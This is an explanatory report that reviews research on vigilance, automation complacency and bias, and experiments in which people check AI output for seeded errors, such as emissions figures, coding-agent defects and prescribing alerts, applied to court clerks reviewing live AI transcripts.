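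Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether a long watch lowers people's sensitivity to signals or raises their threshold for reporting them. According to *The vigilance decrement*, Broadbent and Gregory found that people became more cautious about reporting a signal but no worse at recognising one. In the same year, Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. Swets reviewed the studies up to 1977 and concluded that people almost always raise their threshold as time passes. Sensitivity fell less often, and by about 20 per cent when it did.

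The psychologist Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that sensitivity falls only when items arrive quickly and the observer must also compare each one with a standard held in memory. In one of his experiments, people listened for a slightly louder tone in a series of tones. They got worse at telling the difference when the tones came 30 times a minute, but not when they came 15 times a minute. When the target was a tone inside a burst of noise, so that people had no standard to remember, sensitivity did not fall at either speed.

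If that rule extended to transcripts, it would be a problem for live review, in which the clerk compares each line with her memory of what the witness said. But a later meta-analysis, published by See and colleagues in 1995, complicated the rule. It covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies, and sensitivity fell in the great majority of them. When the task was to compare letters or numbers with memory, rather than lights or sounds, presenting items faster did not make sensitivity fall more.

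Others doubt that sensitivity falls much. Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that people make so few false alarms on easy tasks that the number can hardly fall. If people then become more cautious, only their detections drop, and the standard formulas count this as a loss of sensitivity. To test this, the researchers had people watch a series of words for the names of four-legged animals. Some participants also saw decoys, the names of animals without four legs, which drew more false alarms. When the researchers compared only the responses to targets and decoys, they found that people had become more cautious but no worse at telling the two apart.

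That experiment resembles reading a transcript more than most do, because it used words and their meanings. Its results also agree with *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, which reanalyzed data from 553 people and attributes the decrement to caution and to lapses, moments when people fail to respond at all. By contrast, *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* reports that 56 people who watched for pictures shown slightly longer than the rest both lost sensitivity and became more cautious.

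The evidence that reviewers grow more cautious about reporting errors is firmer than the evidence that they lose the ability to see them. This is mildly encouraging for courts, because restoring lost ability takes rest, while better information about how many errors there are and how much they matter might reduce excess caution.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People also become more cautious when targets are rare. The resulting rise in missed targets is the prevalence effect.

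*The vigilance decrement* describes a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun. Participants saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger than the others. The researchers varied the share of rows with a larger disk from 2 to 36 per cent. When larger disks were more common, participants detected a higher share of them and also raised more false alarms.

False alarms help show whether people miss rare targets because they see them less well or because they have a higher threshold for reporting them. If rarity made people worse at seeing the larger disk, they would miss more targets without necessarily raising fewer false alarms. A higher threshold leads to more misses and fewer false alarms, as in the example of the clerk.

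Raising the threshold can be sensible. Suppose a clerk wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. She should mark a line only when it is more likely to be wrong than right, and that depends on how common errors are. If *p* is the share of lines with an error, and a miss costs *k* times as much as a false alarm, the best threshold in our example is

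*x* = 1 + ½ ln[(1 − *p*) / (*kp*)]

When half of all lines are wrong and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the logarithm is zero and the best threshold is 1. The best threshold rises to 2 if only about 12 per cent of lines are wrong. The table gives the detection rate at the best threshold for several error rates, under two assumptions about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

| Lines with an error | Detection rate if a miss costs the same as a false alarm | Detection rate if a miss costs ten times as much |
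|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 98% |
| 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 4% | 28% | 71% |
| 1% | 10% | 44% |

The clerk's eyesight, hearing and memory are the same in every row. The figures are calculated for an ideal reviewer with an assumed sensitivity of 2, so they don't predict how a real one would perform. A reviewer with a recording should have a much higher sensitivity and would do better in every row. But the table shows how far rarity alone can lower the detection rate, and how much of that loss a reviewer could recover by treating misses as more serious.

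A clerk can therefore miss a larger share of a program's errors when the program is more accurate. Suppose an hour of testimony contains 600 sentences and a program gets 120 of them wrong. A clerk with a threshold of 1 misses 19 of the errors and marks 76 correct sentences as wrong. The court then buys a program that gets only 24 sentences wrong. The clerk learns that most of her suspicions are groundless and raises her threshold to 2. She now misses 12 of the 24 errors, which is half of them, compared with about a sixth before.

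The final transcript is still better, with 12 uncaught errors instead of 19, but only because the new program makes a fifth as many errors as the old one. If it had halved them to 60, and the clerk had raised her threshold by the same amount, she would have missed 30, and a court that counted only the software's errors would still have recorded an improvement.

This may also explain part of the vigilance decrement. In the 1970s, Craig suggested that people begin a watch expecting more signals than they will get, then report fewer as they learn how rare the signals are. His analysis of 30 published studies supported this. A clerk could adjust in the same way over weeks of using a new program, and so become less likely to mark an error just as the court starts to regard her as experienced.

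### The flight simulator experiments

In the experiments described so far, people watched for signals without help, but a reviewer of AI output watches a machine that usually does the job correctly. Wiener, who studied aviation, was writing about complacency among pilots in 1981, but no experiment had yet shown that complacency made people miss failures. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people that showed that it did.

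What appears to be the first of these is described in more detail by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a report for the US Navy. Twenty-four adults aged 19 to 43 sat at a computer with three tasks on one screen:

- They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window.
- They pumped fuel between tanks to keep the two main tanks at a set level, although pumps sometimes stopped working.
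- They supervised a program that watched four gauges for temperature and pressure.

The gauge pointers normally wobbled around the middle of the scale. Sixteen times every ten minutes, one of them shifted off centre. The program usually caught the fault, turned on a red warning light and corrected the gauge within four seconds. When the program failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer and press a key. The fault corrected itself after ten seconds whether or not the participant had noticed it.

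During practice, the researchers asked participants to give the three tasks equal attention. They then told participants that the gauges were automated and to focus on the joystick and the fuel. Participants were also told that the program was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed. A judge implicitly gives a clerk much the same instruction, to hand over the exhibits while keeping an eye on the transcript.

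For some participants, the program's reliability was constant. It caught 14 of every 16 faults for half of them and 9 of every 16 for the other half, leaving two or seven faults per ten minutes for the person to catch. For the remaining participants, the program switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Everyone did four half-hour sessions.

The researchers expected that people with a constant program would decide early how good it was and stop reconsidering. They borrowed this idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who called it premature cognitive commitment. They expected that people whose program kept changing would have less chance to settle on an opinion.

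The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in each of the eleven blocks that followed. After the fourth block, people with the variable program caught more than 80 per cent of its failures, while those with a constant program continued to catch few. All participants had done about equally well when they watched the gauges without automation, so the gap did not come from a difference in skill.

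The program caught no faults in the last 20 minutes. People who had worked with a constant program improved, but they still caught fewer faults than the others. They had learned to ignore the gauges, and still ignored them to some extent when they had to catch every fault themselves.

An attentive person can make up for a less reliable program. If a program catches 9 of 16 faults and a person catches 80 per cent of the rest, together they catch 14.6 on average, slightly more than the 14 caught by a better program whose overseer has stopped looking.

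In the other experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues reported in 1993, people who had only the gauges to watch detected the program's failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the program's reliability was constant. So participants could see the failures, but missed them when they also had to attend to a joystick and fuel pumps.

In an earlier experiment in the 1992 report, automating one of the three tasks helped people with the others. For example, they watched the gauges more accurately when they did not have to use the joystick, although the benefit faded with practice. But when the researchers later asked what had gone wrong in the automated task, participants reported only 25 to 50 per cent of the irregularities, depending on the task. Those figures are rough, since people answered from memory and the researchers had discouraged them from looking for irregularities.

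These results are the strongest laboratory argument for giving a courtroom reviewer no other tasks. The groups were small, and it is unclear from the published summaries how large the difference was between doing one task and doing three. Still, the pattern is hard to explain by a lack of ability.

### Following the machine

The participants in the flight simulator failed to notice something, but people can also notice a system's advice and wrongly follow it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) showed that people using an imperfect decision aid made errors of both omission and commission. They attributed these errors to people using the aid as a shortcut instead of examining the evidence carefully.

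Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argued in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that automation complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention is central to both. On this account, a clerk who never looks at a line and a judge who skims a file because the software has already summarised it have a similar problem, because neither has given enough attention to the evidence that would reveal the mistake.

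Their review found complacency among experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. Neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. A court therefore shouldn't expect much from a memo telling staff to check carefully, and a second reader who sees the same AI suggestion may not be an independent safeguard.

The finding that people watch well when they have one task also has limits. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, note that automation bias occurs even without a second task. They cite Lyell and Coiera, who concluded that people are more likely to trust a machine unduly when its output is harder to verify. A person can check a displaced pointer at a glance, but a judge may have to read the whole file to check a recommendation, so relieving her of other duties might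 not be enough to prevent undue trust.

Some people may also be better at supervising machines than others. *How Multi-Tasking Ability Impacts Performance, Workload, Situation Awareness, Stress and Trust* (2026) examines this possibility in simulated air traffic control, where automation can help controllers when it works and hinder them when it fails. Courts would need evidence specific to transcript review before choosing reviewers for their multitasking ability.

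### Is it reasonable to look less?

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators monitor machines, objected to calling people complacent just because they miss failures. Attention is limited, and someone who rarely checks a reliable system may be using their attention well. To show complacency, an experimenter would have to work out how often an ideal operator should check the system and show that people check it less often.

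The flight simulator experiment illustrates this objection. A fault lasted at most ten seconds, so a participant who wanted to catch every one had to look at the gauges about 60 times in ten minutes. With the more reliable program, those 60 looks would catch only two faults. Meanwhile, the joystick needed constant attention, and the researchers had told participants to focus on tasks other than the gauges. Missed faults also corrected themselves, so a sensible participant might well have neglected the gauges.

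Parts of the experiment are hard to reconcile with this defence. With the less reliable program, an operator would catch seven faults in 60 looks, or about one in every nine looks. An ideal operator should therefore have watched that program more closely than the more reliable one. Yet detection rates did not differ significantly between the two groups with constant reliability.

The people with the variable program also caught more failures without doing significantly worse at the joystick or the fuel task. Their program was as reliable on average as the programs of the constant groups taken together. If the constant groups could have watched the gauges better without doing worse at the other tasks, they were not making the best use of their attention.

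Moray's defenders can still reply that an unpredictable machine gives people a good reason to look more often, because each look shows them how it is currently performing. With only 24 people split among four conditions, the experiment could also easily have missed real harm to performance on the other tasks, or a real difference between the two constant groups. It casts doubt on whether the participants divided their attention ideally, but it doesn't show how far they fell short.

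The objection matters more for how courts assign blame than for whether they need to worry. A clerk may reasonably put the exhibits first, but the litigant is the one harmed when the transcript drops a "not". In the earlier formula, the clerk is acting on her own value of *k*, while the litigant would want a much higher one. If so, telling her to be less complacent doesn't address the problem, because the court has given her duties that make it reasonable to neglect the transcript.

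### From gauges to sentences

These findings may not carry over to courtrooms. Hancock, whom Hemmerich and colleagues discuss, argues that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where an experimenter makes people watch something pointless. They also cite a study that found no loss of sensitivity over time in people inspecting mammograms, where a miss could mean an undetected cancer. But studies of automated driving and surveillance have found declines in realistic settings, so high stakes can't fully prevent them. A clerk's motivation probably falls between that of a laboratory volunteer and a mammogram reader, because she knows the record matters but may never hear about the errors she missed.

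At 160 words a minute, a transcript with a word error rate of 0.5 per cent has eight errors in ten minutes, about as many as the less reliable gauge program left for the participants to catch. At around 0.1 per cent, it has about as many as the more reliable program left. But the clerk has to look for them among 1,600 words instead of on four gauges.

Comparing text with speech also takes more work than comparing a pointer with the centre of a scale, because the clerk has to remember what was said or replay a recording, whereas the centre of the scale is always on the screen. If selecting a response and recalling a sentence compete for the same central bottleneck, an interruption could disrupt this checking more than it disrupts watching gauges.

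On the other hand, the meaning of a sentence can help a reader notice an error. If every other question was about a house, a reader can suspect "I did not see him near the horse" without remembering the testimony. But meaning doesn't help with an error like "I did see him near the house that night", because the sentence makes sense. Gauges have no equivalent of this kind of error. Simulator studies don't show how many such errors a reader would catch, because none of their failures depended on what a sentence meant.

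## Experiments on people checking AI output

A wrong figure in a report, a wrong drug on a prescription or a wrong line of computer code usually looks much like the right one, whereas a gauge that has drifted off centre looks wrong at a glance. Several research teams have measured how many of the harder-to-see errors people catch. Most of them plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the output beforehand so that they can count how many each reviewer misses.

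### How many errors reviewers catch

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. The researchers showed 2,784 American crowdworkers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with one value that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and participants had to decide whether the value was right. The researchers had written the values themselves, modelling the wrong ones on mistakes that language models make with such tables. They used the first three tables to shape participants' impression of the AI and scored only the last seven, in which four values were wrong.

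The detection rate depended on the kind of mistake. Participants caught 82 per cent of values with a wrong digit and about 77 per cent of values taken from the wrong cell, which belonged to another year or another category of emissions. They caught only 31 per cent of values that broke one of the validity rules listed on the screen, such as the rule that a figure had to cover the whole company. The average across the four types of mistake is about 67 per cent, counting wrong years and wrong categories separately.

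The conditions favoured the participants. The table was on the same screen as the AI's value, they had no other task, and more than half of the scored values were wrong, which gave attentive participants reason to be suspicious. They still missed about a third of the errors. On one difficult table the AI's value was right, but only 21 per cent of participants accepted it. Overall, participants were right 66 to 68 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for someone who rejected every value without looking.

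Half of the participants had to type the correct value whenever they rejected the AI's. This made them reject fewer values, so they let more errors through but also raised fewer false alarms. Beck and colleagues stress the missed errors and suggest that one group of people should judge the output while another corrects it. But accuracy was 68 per cent with the typing and 66 per cent without, and the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to object, but no worse at telling right values from wrong ones. That reluctance might still be a problem in court, where a missed error usually does more harm than a false alarm and a clerk who corrects a transcript always has to type.

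A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, but it was only £0.75, so this is weak evidence about whether larger rewards would work. Attitudes mattered more. People who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors than people who liked it. However, the researchers measured attitudes in only 1,230 participants, and they could not assign attitudes at random as they did the typing and the bonus.

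Expertise does not guarantee better results, although the tasks differ too much to compare directly. Biro and colleagues (2025) had primary care doctors review AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. The PcMED Project's summary for clinicians, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, reports that the doctors missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 participants failed to deal adequately with the errors. These figures imply that only about 20 doctors took part, so the true miss rate could be much higher or lower.

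*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which teachers had a much easier check. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw one pupil's exercise with five answers, each already labelled right or wrong, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others, so the suggestion was always three points off. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the suggested mark, and others read that an AI had.

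The researchers measured the gap between the teacher's final mark and the fair one. When the suggested mark was too harsh, the average gap was 1.4 points for a colleague's suggestion and 1.6 for an AI's. After adjustment for teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.3 points and statistically significant. When the suggested mark was too generous, the average gap was 1.9 points for a colleague's suggestion and 1.8 for an AI's, and the difference was not significant.

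A teacher who left the suggestion unchanged would have had a gap of three points. On average, teachers removed about half of a harsh error and less than half of a generous one, though the check required little more than counting the correct answers. These averages don't show how many teachers detected the error, because a gap of 1.5 could mean that every teacher moved halfway to the fair mark, or that half corrected it fully and half did nothing. Some teachers may also have disagreed with the benchmark, since several wrote that they take a pupil's illness or family circumstances into account.

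Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers deferred to the harsh AI because it seemed competent. This explanation is less well supported than the result on harsh marks itself, because teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague in both situations, and gave these ratings only after they had chosen a mark.

### Silent defects and confident reviewers

Reviewers who miss an error often feel sure they have done the job properly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to build six short functions with an AI coding agent, a program that writes and edits code by itself. The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made an automatic check fail, with a comment that pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that the check did not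 catch. Participants knew the check covered only basic functions.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39 per cent. The rate varied from 8 per cent on the hardest task to 75 per cent on the easiest, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Advanced programmers resolved 57 per cent and beginners 17 per cent, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

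After each task, participants rated how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. They gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they had missed a silent defect. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had found the defect. Halfway through the session, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Participants resolved 51 per cent of silent defects in the second half, compared with 28 per cent in the first, but their average confidence fell only from 4.17 to 4.09.

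A supervisor therefore learns little by asking a reviewer whether she is sure. Asking how thoroughly she checked may be more useful, if her rating is compared with her own ratings on other tasks. Sixteen participants found one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking almost a full point more thorough on the task where they found the defect. Comparing ratings between people revealed little, because someone who always claims to be thorough may not check more than anyone else.

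The researchers also looked for outward signs of good checking. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average when they recognised a silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone on repairs. They also spent a larger share of the time without typing when they succeeded, which may reflect reading and thinking. Eye movements, heart and breathing measurements from a smartwatch, typing speed and cursor movement did not reliably separate success from failure, so a clerk who is studying a doubtful sentence may look the same as one who is distracted.

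### How the AI's record changes effort

Reviewers may check an AI's output less carefully when they think the AI is more accurate. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, a researcher at Harvard Business School, tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 résumés for a software engineering job. According to the HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, he gave each recruiter either no AI or one that was about 99, 85 or 75 per cent accurate, and the recruiters knew which they had.

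Recruiters given an AI that was 75 per cent accurate outperformed those given one that was 85 per cent accurate. They spent longer on each application and were less likely to simply accept the recommendation. A recruiter who accepted everything the better AI recommended would make 15 mistakes in every 100 decisions. One using the worse AI would start with 25 mistakes and have to fix more than 10 of them, or 40 per cent, without changing any correct recommendation, to do better. The experiment therefore gives no reason for choosing a less accurate AI for tasks in which people catch a smaller share of errors than that.

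Beck and colleagues' result seems to conflict with this. The AI got the first three values right for half of their participants and all three wrong for the other half, yet the two groups did equally well on the remaining seven tables. This may be because Dell'Acqua told people how accurate their AI was, while Beck's crowdworkers had to notice the early errors themselves. Three tables may also have been too few for people to form an opinion of the AI, or to change one they already had.

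A visible error might do more to improve checking. The programmers resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The difference was statistically significant, even after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Dissanayake and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a failure makes people look harder, but only briefly.

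But the second group consisted of six people, and the researchers call the finding suggestive. Participants resolved 39 per cent of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If the failure had made people more alert and the effect had then worn off, their rate should have returned to about that level instead of dropping to 9 per cent. Most of the contrast comes from how badly the six people did. The counts are also off by one. Participants resolved 14 of the 35 silent defects that came after a failure, but the two groups' successes, 12 and 1, add up to 13. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, its rate doubles to 18 per cent.

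Overall, participants caught about the same share of silent defects after a visible failure (40 per cent) as before it (39 per cent). A clerk who finds a glaring mistake in a transcript may read the next few lines more carefully, but this experiment is too small to show how long the extra care lasts.

### Interruptions, complexity and haste

None of these studies gave reviewers a second job or varied how much time they had. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, came closer by interrupting people while they worked. They had 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree use a simulated hospital system to prescribe drugs for nine fictional patients. For each patient, one of the listed drugs was dangerous, and the student was supposed to leave it out.

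In three cases the system gave no alerts. In three it correctly warned of the dangerous drug. In the other three it gave no alert for the dangerous drug but warned about a safe one. The students knew that the alerts were sometimes wrong and that they should check them against the system's built-in drug reference.

In each set of three cases, one was simple, with three drugs and three other facts about the patient. Another was equally simple, but a different task interrupted the student while she was reading the drug reference. To continue, she had to find and remember three pieces of information and calculate a dose. The third case was complex, with eight drugs and nine other facts.

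| Share of students who missed the dangerous drug | Simple case | Simple case with interruption | Complex case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 46% | 55% | 48% |
| Faulty alerts | 79% | 79% | 75% |

Faulty alerts made students far more likely to miss the error, and in the simple case they led 69 per cent of students to withhold a safe drug. Correct alerts cut the share who missed the dangerous drug in that case to 8 per cent. So even students with no competing task relied heavily on the alerts, whereas people in the 1993 automation experiment became complacent only when they had several tasks at once.

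Neither interruptions nor complexity had a significant effect. With faulty alerts, students missed the same share of errors whether or not the researchers interrupted them. They followed the false warnings somewhat less often after an interruption (60 per cent), but the difference could be chance. Without alerts, interrupted students missed 9 percentage points more of the errors, but that difference was not significant either.

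This null result matters because many people would have predicted the opposite, but it doesn't show that interruptions are harmless. Lyell and colleagues designed the study to detect differences of 25 percentage points or more, so they could easily have missed an effect half that size. They also left out cases in which students never opened the drug reference and so never triggered the interruption. In the condition without alerts, this removed 36 of the 120 students, presumably including many who were not checking at all. With faulty alerts, the detection rate was already so low that it could not fall much further.

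The interruption was also mild compared with what a clerk faces. It came once per case, and the patient's details were still on the screen afterwards, so the experiment tested whether people could resume a check with the same information in front of them. In a courtroom, testimony continues while the clerk is busy.

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) describes a second analysis of the same students, which found that those who missed errors reported less mental effort than those who caught them. If overload had caused the misses, we would expect the opposite. A likely explanation is that checking is hard work and the students who missed errors did less of it. If so, a reviewer who reports that the work is easy may not be checking. But the finding concerns effort that students chose to make, so it doesn't show what happens when someone else adds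 to their work.

Some evidence suggests that people check AI output less carefully under time pressure. Beck and colleagues cite work by Rastogi and colleagues (2022) in which people stuck more closely to an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, several of whom described checking less when they were busy or when little was at stake. One said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless." Others let their attention wander to things like YouTube while the AI worked. Interviews can't establish how many errors this causes, and the users may not know either, since another said that when she was really busy she might not notice that she had stopped evaluating the output.

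### What a check costs

The share of errors people catch varies so much between these studies partly because some errors require much less time, effort and knowledge to detect than others. The crowdworkers could catch a wrong digit by comparing two numbers on one screen, but to catch a broken rule they had to understand what the number in the table meant.

A reviewer who wants to use her time well should make a check only when it is worth its cost. Suppose that an item is wrong with probability *p*, that the check would reveal the error with probability *q*, and that a missed error does harm *L*. The check is worth making if

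*pqL* > *c*

where *c* is what it costs, in the same units as the harm. If one line in a hundred is wrong, a check always reveals the error, and the reviewer considers a missed error as bad as losing ten minutes, then each check is worth up to six seconds of her time. She will glance at a line but won't spend 20 seconds replaying it. Expensive checks are therefore the first to go, and they go sooner as the AI improves and *p* falls.

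The programmers' experiment shows that this process fails when the reviewer doesn't think of the right test. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Running the example that came with the task would not reveal the error, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it in seconds, because the balance would not be zero.

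In 65 of the 71 tasks with silent defects, participants did something beyond the compulsory check, such as running an example or asking the agent to check its own work. In only 40 did they examine a risk specific to the task. Of those 40, 35 produced evidence that exposed the defect, 30 led the participant to recognise it, and 26 ended in a successful repair. (Two further repairs came about in other ways.) The chain of success rates is

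40/71 × 35/40 × 30/35 × 26/30 = 26/71

or about 56, 88, 86 and 87 per cent at the four steps. Most of the loss came at the first step, where people checked something that could not have revealed the problem. A court that logs whether a clerk opened the recording would have counted nearly all of these participants as diligent.

People can miss an error even when the source that would reveal it is easy to reach. The medical students had the drug reference inside the prescribing system. In cases where they opened it, they spent 34 per cent of their time reading it when there were no alerts, 27 per cent when alerts were faulty and 18 per cent when alerts were correct. Students who did not open the page about the dangerous drug were generally more likely to miss the error. Those who did open it still had to connect a warning on the page with a fact about the patient, and 46 per cent of participants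 with faulty alerts and 35 per cent of those without alerts missed the error despite opening the page.

Students also spent less time checking each drug when a case involved more of them. They devoted 34 per cent of their time to the reference in simple cases, which had three drugs, and 20 per cent in complex cases, which had eight. If we apply these shares to the median time per case, they read for about 55 seconds in simple cases and 63 seconds in complex ones, or roughly 18 and 8 seconds per drug. Yet they missed no more errors in the complex cases. According to *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts*, students were about as likely to open the page for the dangerous drug in both, so they may have known enough to save time by guessing which drugs needed checking.

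Omissions are harder to notice. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that draft clinical notes from spoken consultations, points out that a clinician has to recognise what is missing from a note even though nothing on the page looks wrong. A missing "not" in a transcript of testimony poses the same problem on a smaller scale.

Finding such omissions afterwards requires listening to the recording, which takes about an hour per hour of testimony at normal speed, however good the transcript is. As transcripts become more accurate, the reviewer finds fewer errors in that hour. At 160 words a minute and a word error rate of 0.5 per cent, she could find an error every 75 seconds. At 0.05 per cent, she could find one about every 12 minutes.

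### Checking with no other work to do

The studies differ too much for an average to be meaningful, but the table shows that few of their differences involve workload.

| Study | Task and reviewers | Errors in the output | Workload or time pressure varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 crowdworkers checked emissions figures | 4 of 7 scored values | No | Caught 31–82%, depending on the error |
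| Goulas and colleagues | 1,339 teachers reviewed one mark each | Every mark, by 3 points | No | Average gap of 1.4–1.9 points left |
| Biro and colleagues, via PcMED Project | Doctors reviewed draft replies to patients | Some of the drafts | No sign of it | Caught about a third |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers reviewed an agent's code | 4 of 6 tasks, 2 of them silent | No | Resolved 39% of silent defects |
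| Dell'Acqua, via HBS AI Institute | 181 recruiters assessed résumés | About 1%, 15% or 25% of predictions | No | 75% AI group outperformed 85% AI group |
| Lyell and colleagues | 120 medical students prescribed drugs | One unflagged error per case with faulty alerts | Interruptions and complexity | Caught 21–25% with faulty alerts |

The experiments show that people often miss errors in automated output even when checking it is their only task. Most of the reviewers were volunteers or crowdworkers whose mistakes couldn't affect a real patient or pupil, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But most of the known error rates were far higher than in a good transcript, and the prevalence effect suggests that this made the reviewers more suspicious. We don't know which of these differences matters more.

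A busy clerk would probably catch fewer errors than the same clerk reading the same text without other work, as the experiments on dual tasks and on gauges suggest. But neither 67 per cent nor 21 per cent is an upper limit on her detection rate, because her text isn't a table of emissions. Even if we knew her rate in a quiet room, these experiments don't show whether handling exhibits and log notes would lower it by five points or fifty.

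Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, describe a job much closer to the clerk's. In their example, a submarine technician operates the combat systems and is also supposed to review an AI's analyses of possible cyberattacks. They propose estimating how busy the crew is from records the vessel already keeps, such as its depth and the number of nearby ships, and sending the technician fewer low-value alerts when the load is high. They collected no data on reviewers, and they describe the link between these records and worse human review as a hypothesis.

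Courts still lack an experiment that tests whether marking exhibits and logging notes affects how many transcript errors clerks catch. Researchers could give clerks the same transcripts with the same seeded errors and randomly assign them to check the transcripts with or without these other tasks. To distinguish a 60 per cent detection rate from a 50 per cent rate with the usual 80 per cent power, they would need about 385 errors in each condition, and more because errors seen by the same clerk are not independent. At a word error rate of 0.5 per cent, 385 errors correspond to about eight hours of continuous testimony per condition.

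## Studies of people who transcribe, interpret and correct speech

Correcting live AI transcripts is a new job in court, but several older jobs resemble it. Simultaneous interpreters translate one sentence while they hear the next. Stenographers and live captioners write down what people say as they speak. Medical transcriptionists correct speech-recognition errors in doctors' dictation, although they can replay the recording. All of them have training that a courtroom clerk lacks, and none has to label exhibits at the same time.

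### Interpreters on a tightrope

Skilled interpreters make mistakes even in passages that contain nothing difficult. Daniel Gile, an interpreter and researcher, developed a model in the early 1980s to explain why. He divides simultaneous interpreting into three efforts: listening to the speech and analysing it, keeping it in short-term memory, and producing the translation. Coordinating the three takes further capacity. Gile (1999), in *Testing the Effort Models' tightrope hypothesis in simultaneous interpreting*, writes the total demand as

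Total = L + M + P + C

where L is listening, M is memory, P is production and C is coordination. The plus signs are loose, because the efforts may share some resources, but Gile assumes that each additional effort adds to the load. He leaves open which efforts draw on the same mental resources, the question that multiple-resource theory tries to answer.

Daniel Gile's tightrope hypothesis is that interpreters work close to the limit of their capacity most of the time. If so, a small extra demand is enough to cause a mistake, and the mistake may come later than the demand. For example, an interpreter who concentrates on an unfamiliar name may get the name right but miss the easy clause that follows.

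To test the hypothesis, Gile had ten professionals interpret a recorded answer from English into French twice in a row. Nine of them had at least 15 years' experience. The new head of Kodak had given the answer at a press conference, and it lasted 100 seconds and contained 245 words. Gile translated its one technical term for the interpreters beforehand. He counted only flagrant errors and omissions, and asked other interpreters to confirm them. The first interpretations still contained 62, or about six per interpreter.

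Only one or two interpreters had trouble with 8 of the 17 problem passages. This suggests that the passages themselves were not too hard, because most of the interpreters should then have had trouble in the same places. On the second attempt, five interpreters made fewer mistakes, as Gile expected. Yet six of the nine with a usable second recording got something wrong that they had got right the first time, including one who changed "perhaps" to "certainly".

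Gile attributes the new mistakes to overload. Lack of knowledge can't explain them, since these people had just translated the same words correctly. But a brief lapse of attention unrelated to load would produce the same pattern, and so would a decision to paraphrase more freely the second time. Gile didn't measure anyone's spare capacity, and he accepts that his methods were indirect. The experiment does show that experts can lose parts of the meaning within two minutes, at an ordinary speaking pace, in material they have already heard.

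Like an interpreter, a clerk who checks a live transcript has to listen and remember, but she compares and types instead of translating. Not having to produce every sentence makes her work much easier, but she does have to write log notes. Gile cites his earlier experiment with students of consecutive interpreting, in which the interpreter listens first and translates afterwards. Students who took notes got proper names wrong more often than those who didn't. An experienced clerk probably takes notes with less effort than these beginners, but she still has to record names correctly.

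Text can also help a listener. Gile describes a 1998 dissertation in which Lamberger-Felber found that interpreters benefited from having the speaker's manuscript. Zhao and Pöchhacker (2025), in *Quality in simultaneous interpreting with text*, observe that interpreters at United Nations conferences commonly use a script, but that researchers know little about how it affects the quality of interpreting. With a script, interpreters know in advance what the speaker plans to say. A machine transcript appears after the words and may be wrong, so the clerk can't rely on it in the same way.

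### Why interpreters work in pairs

Interpreters usually take turns of about 30 minutes. In 1998, Moser-Mercer, Künzli and Korac published a pilot study of longer turns, in which they examined the quality of the interpreting and measured cortisol, a stress hormone. According to Korpal's *Interpreting as a Stressful Activity* (2016), they concluded that long turns may increase stress and make the interpreting worse. Only five interpreters took part, and Korpal warns against generalising from them.

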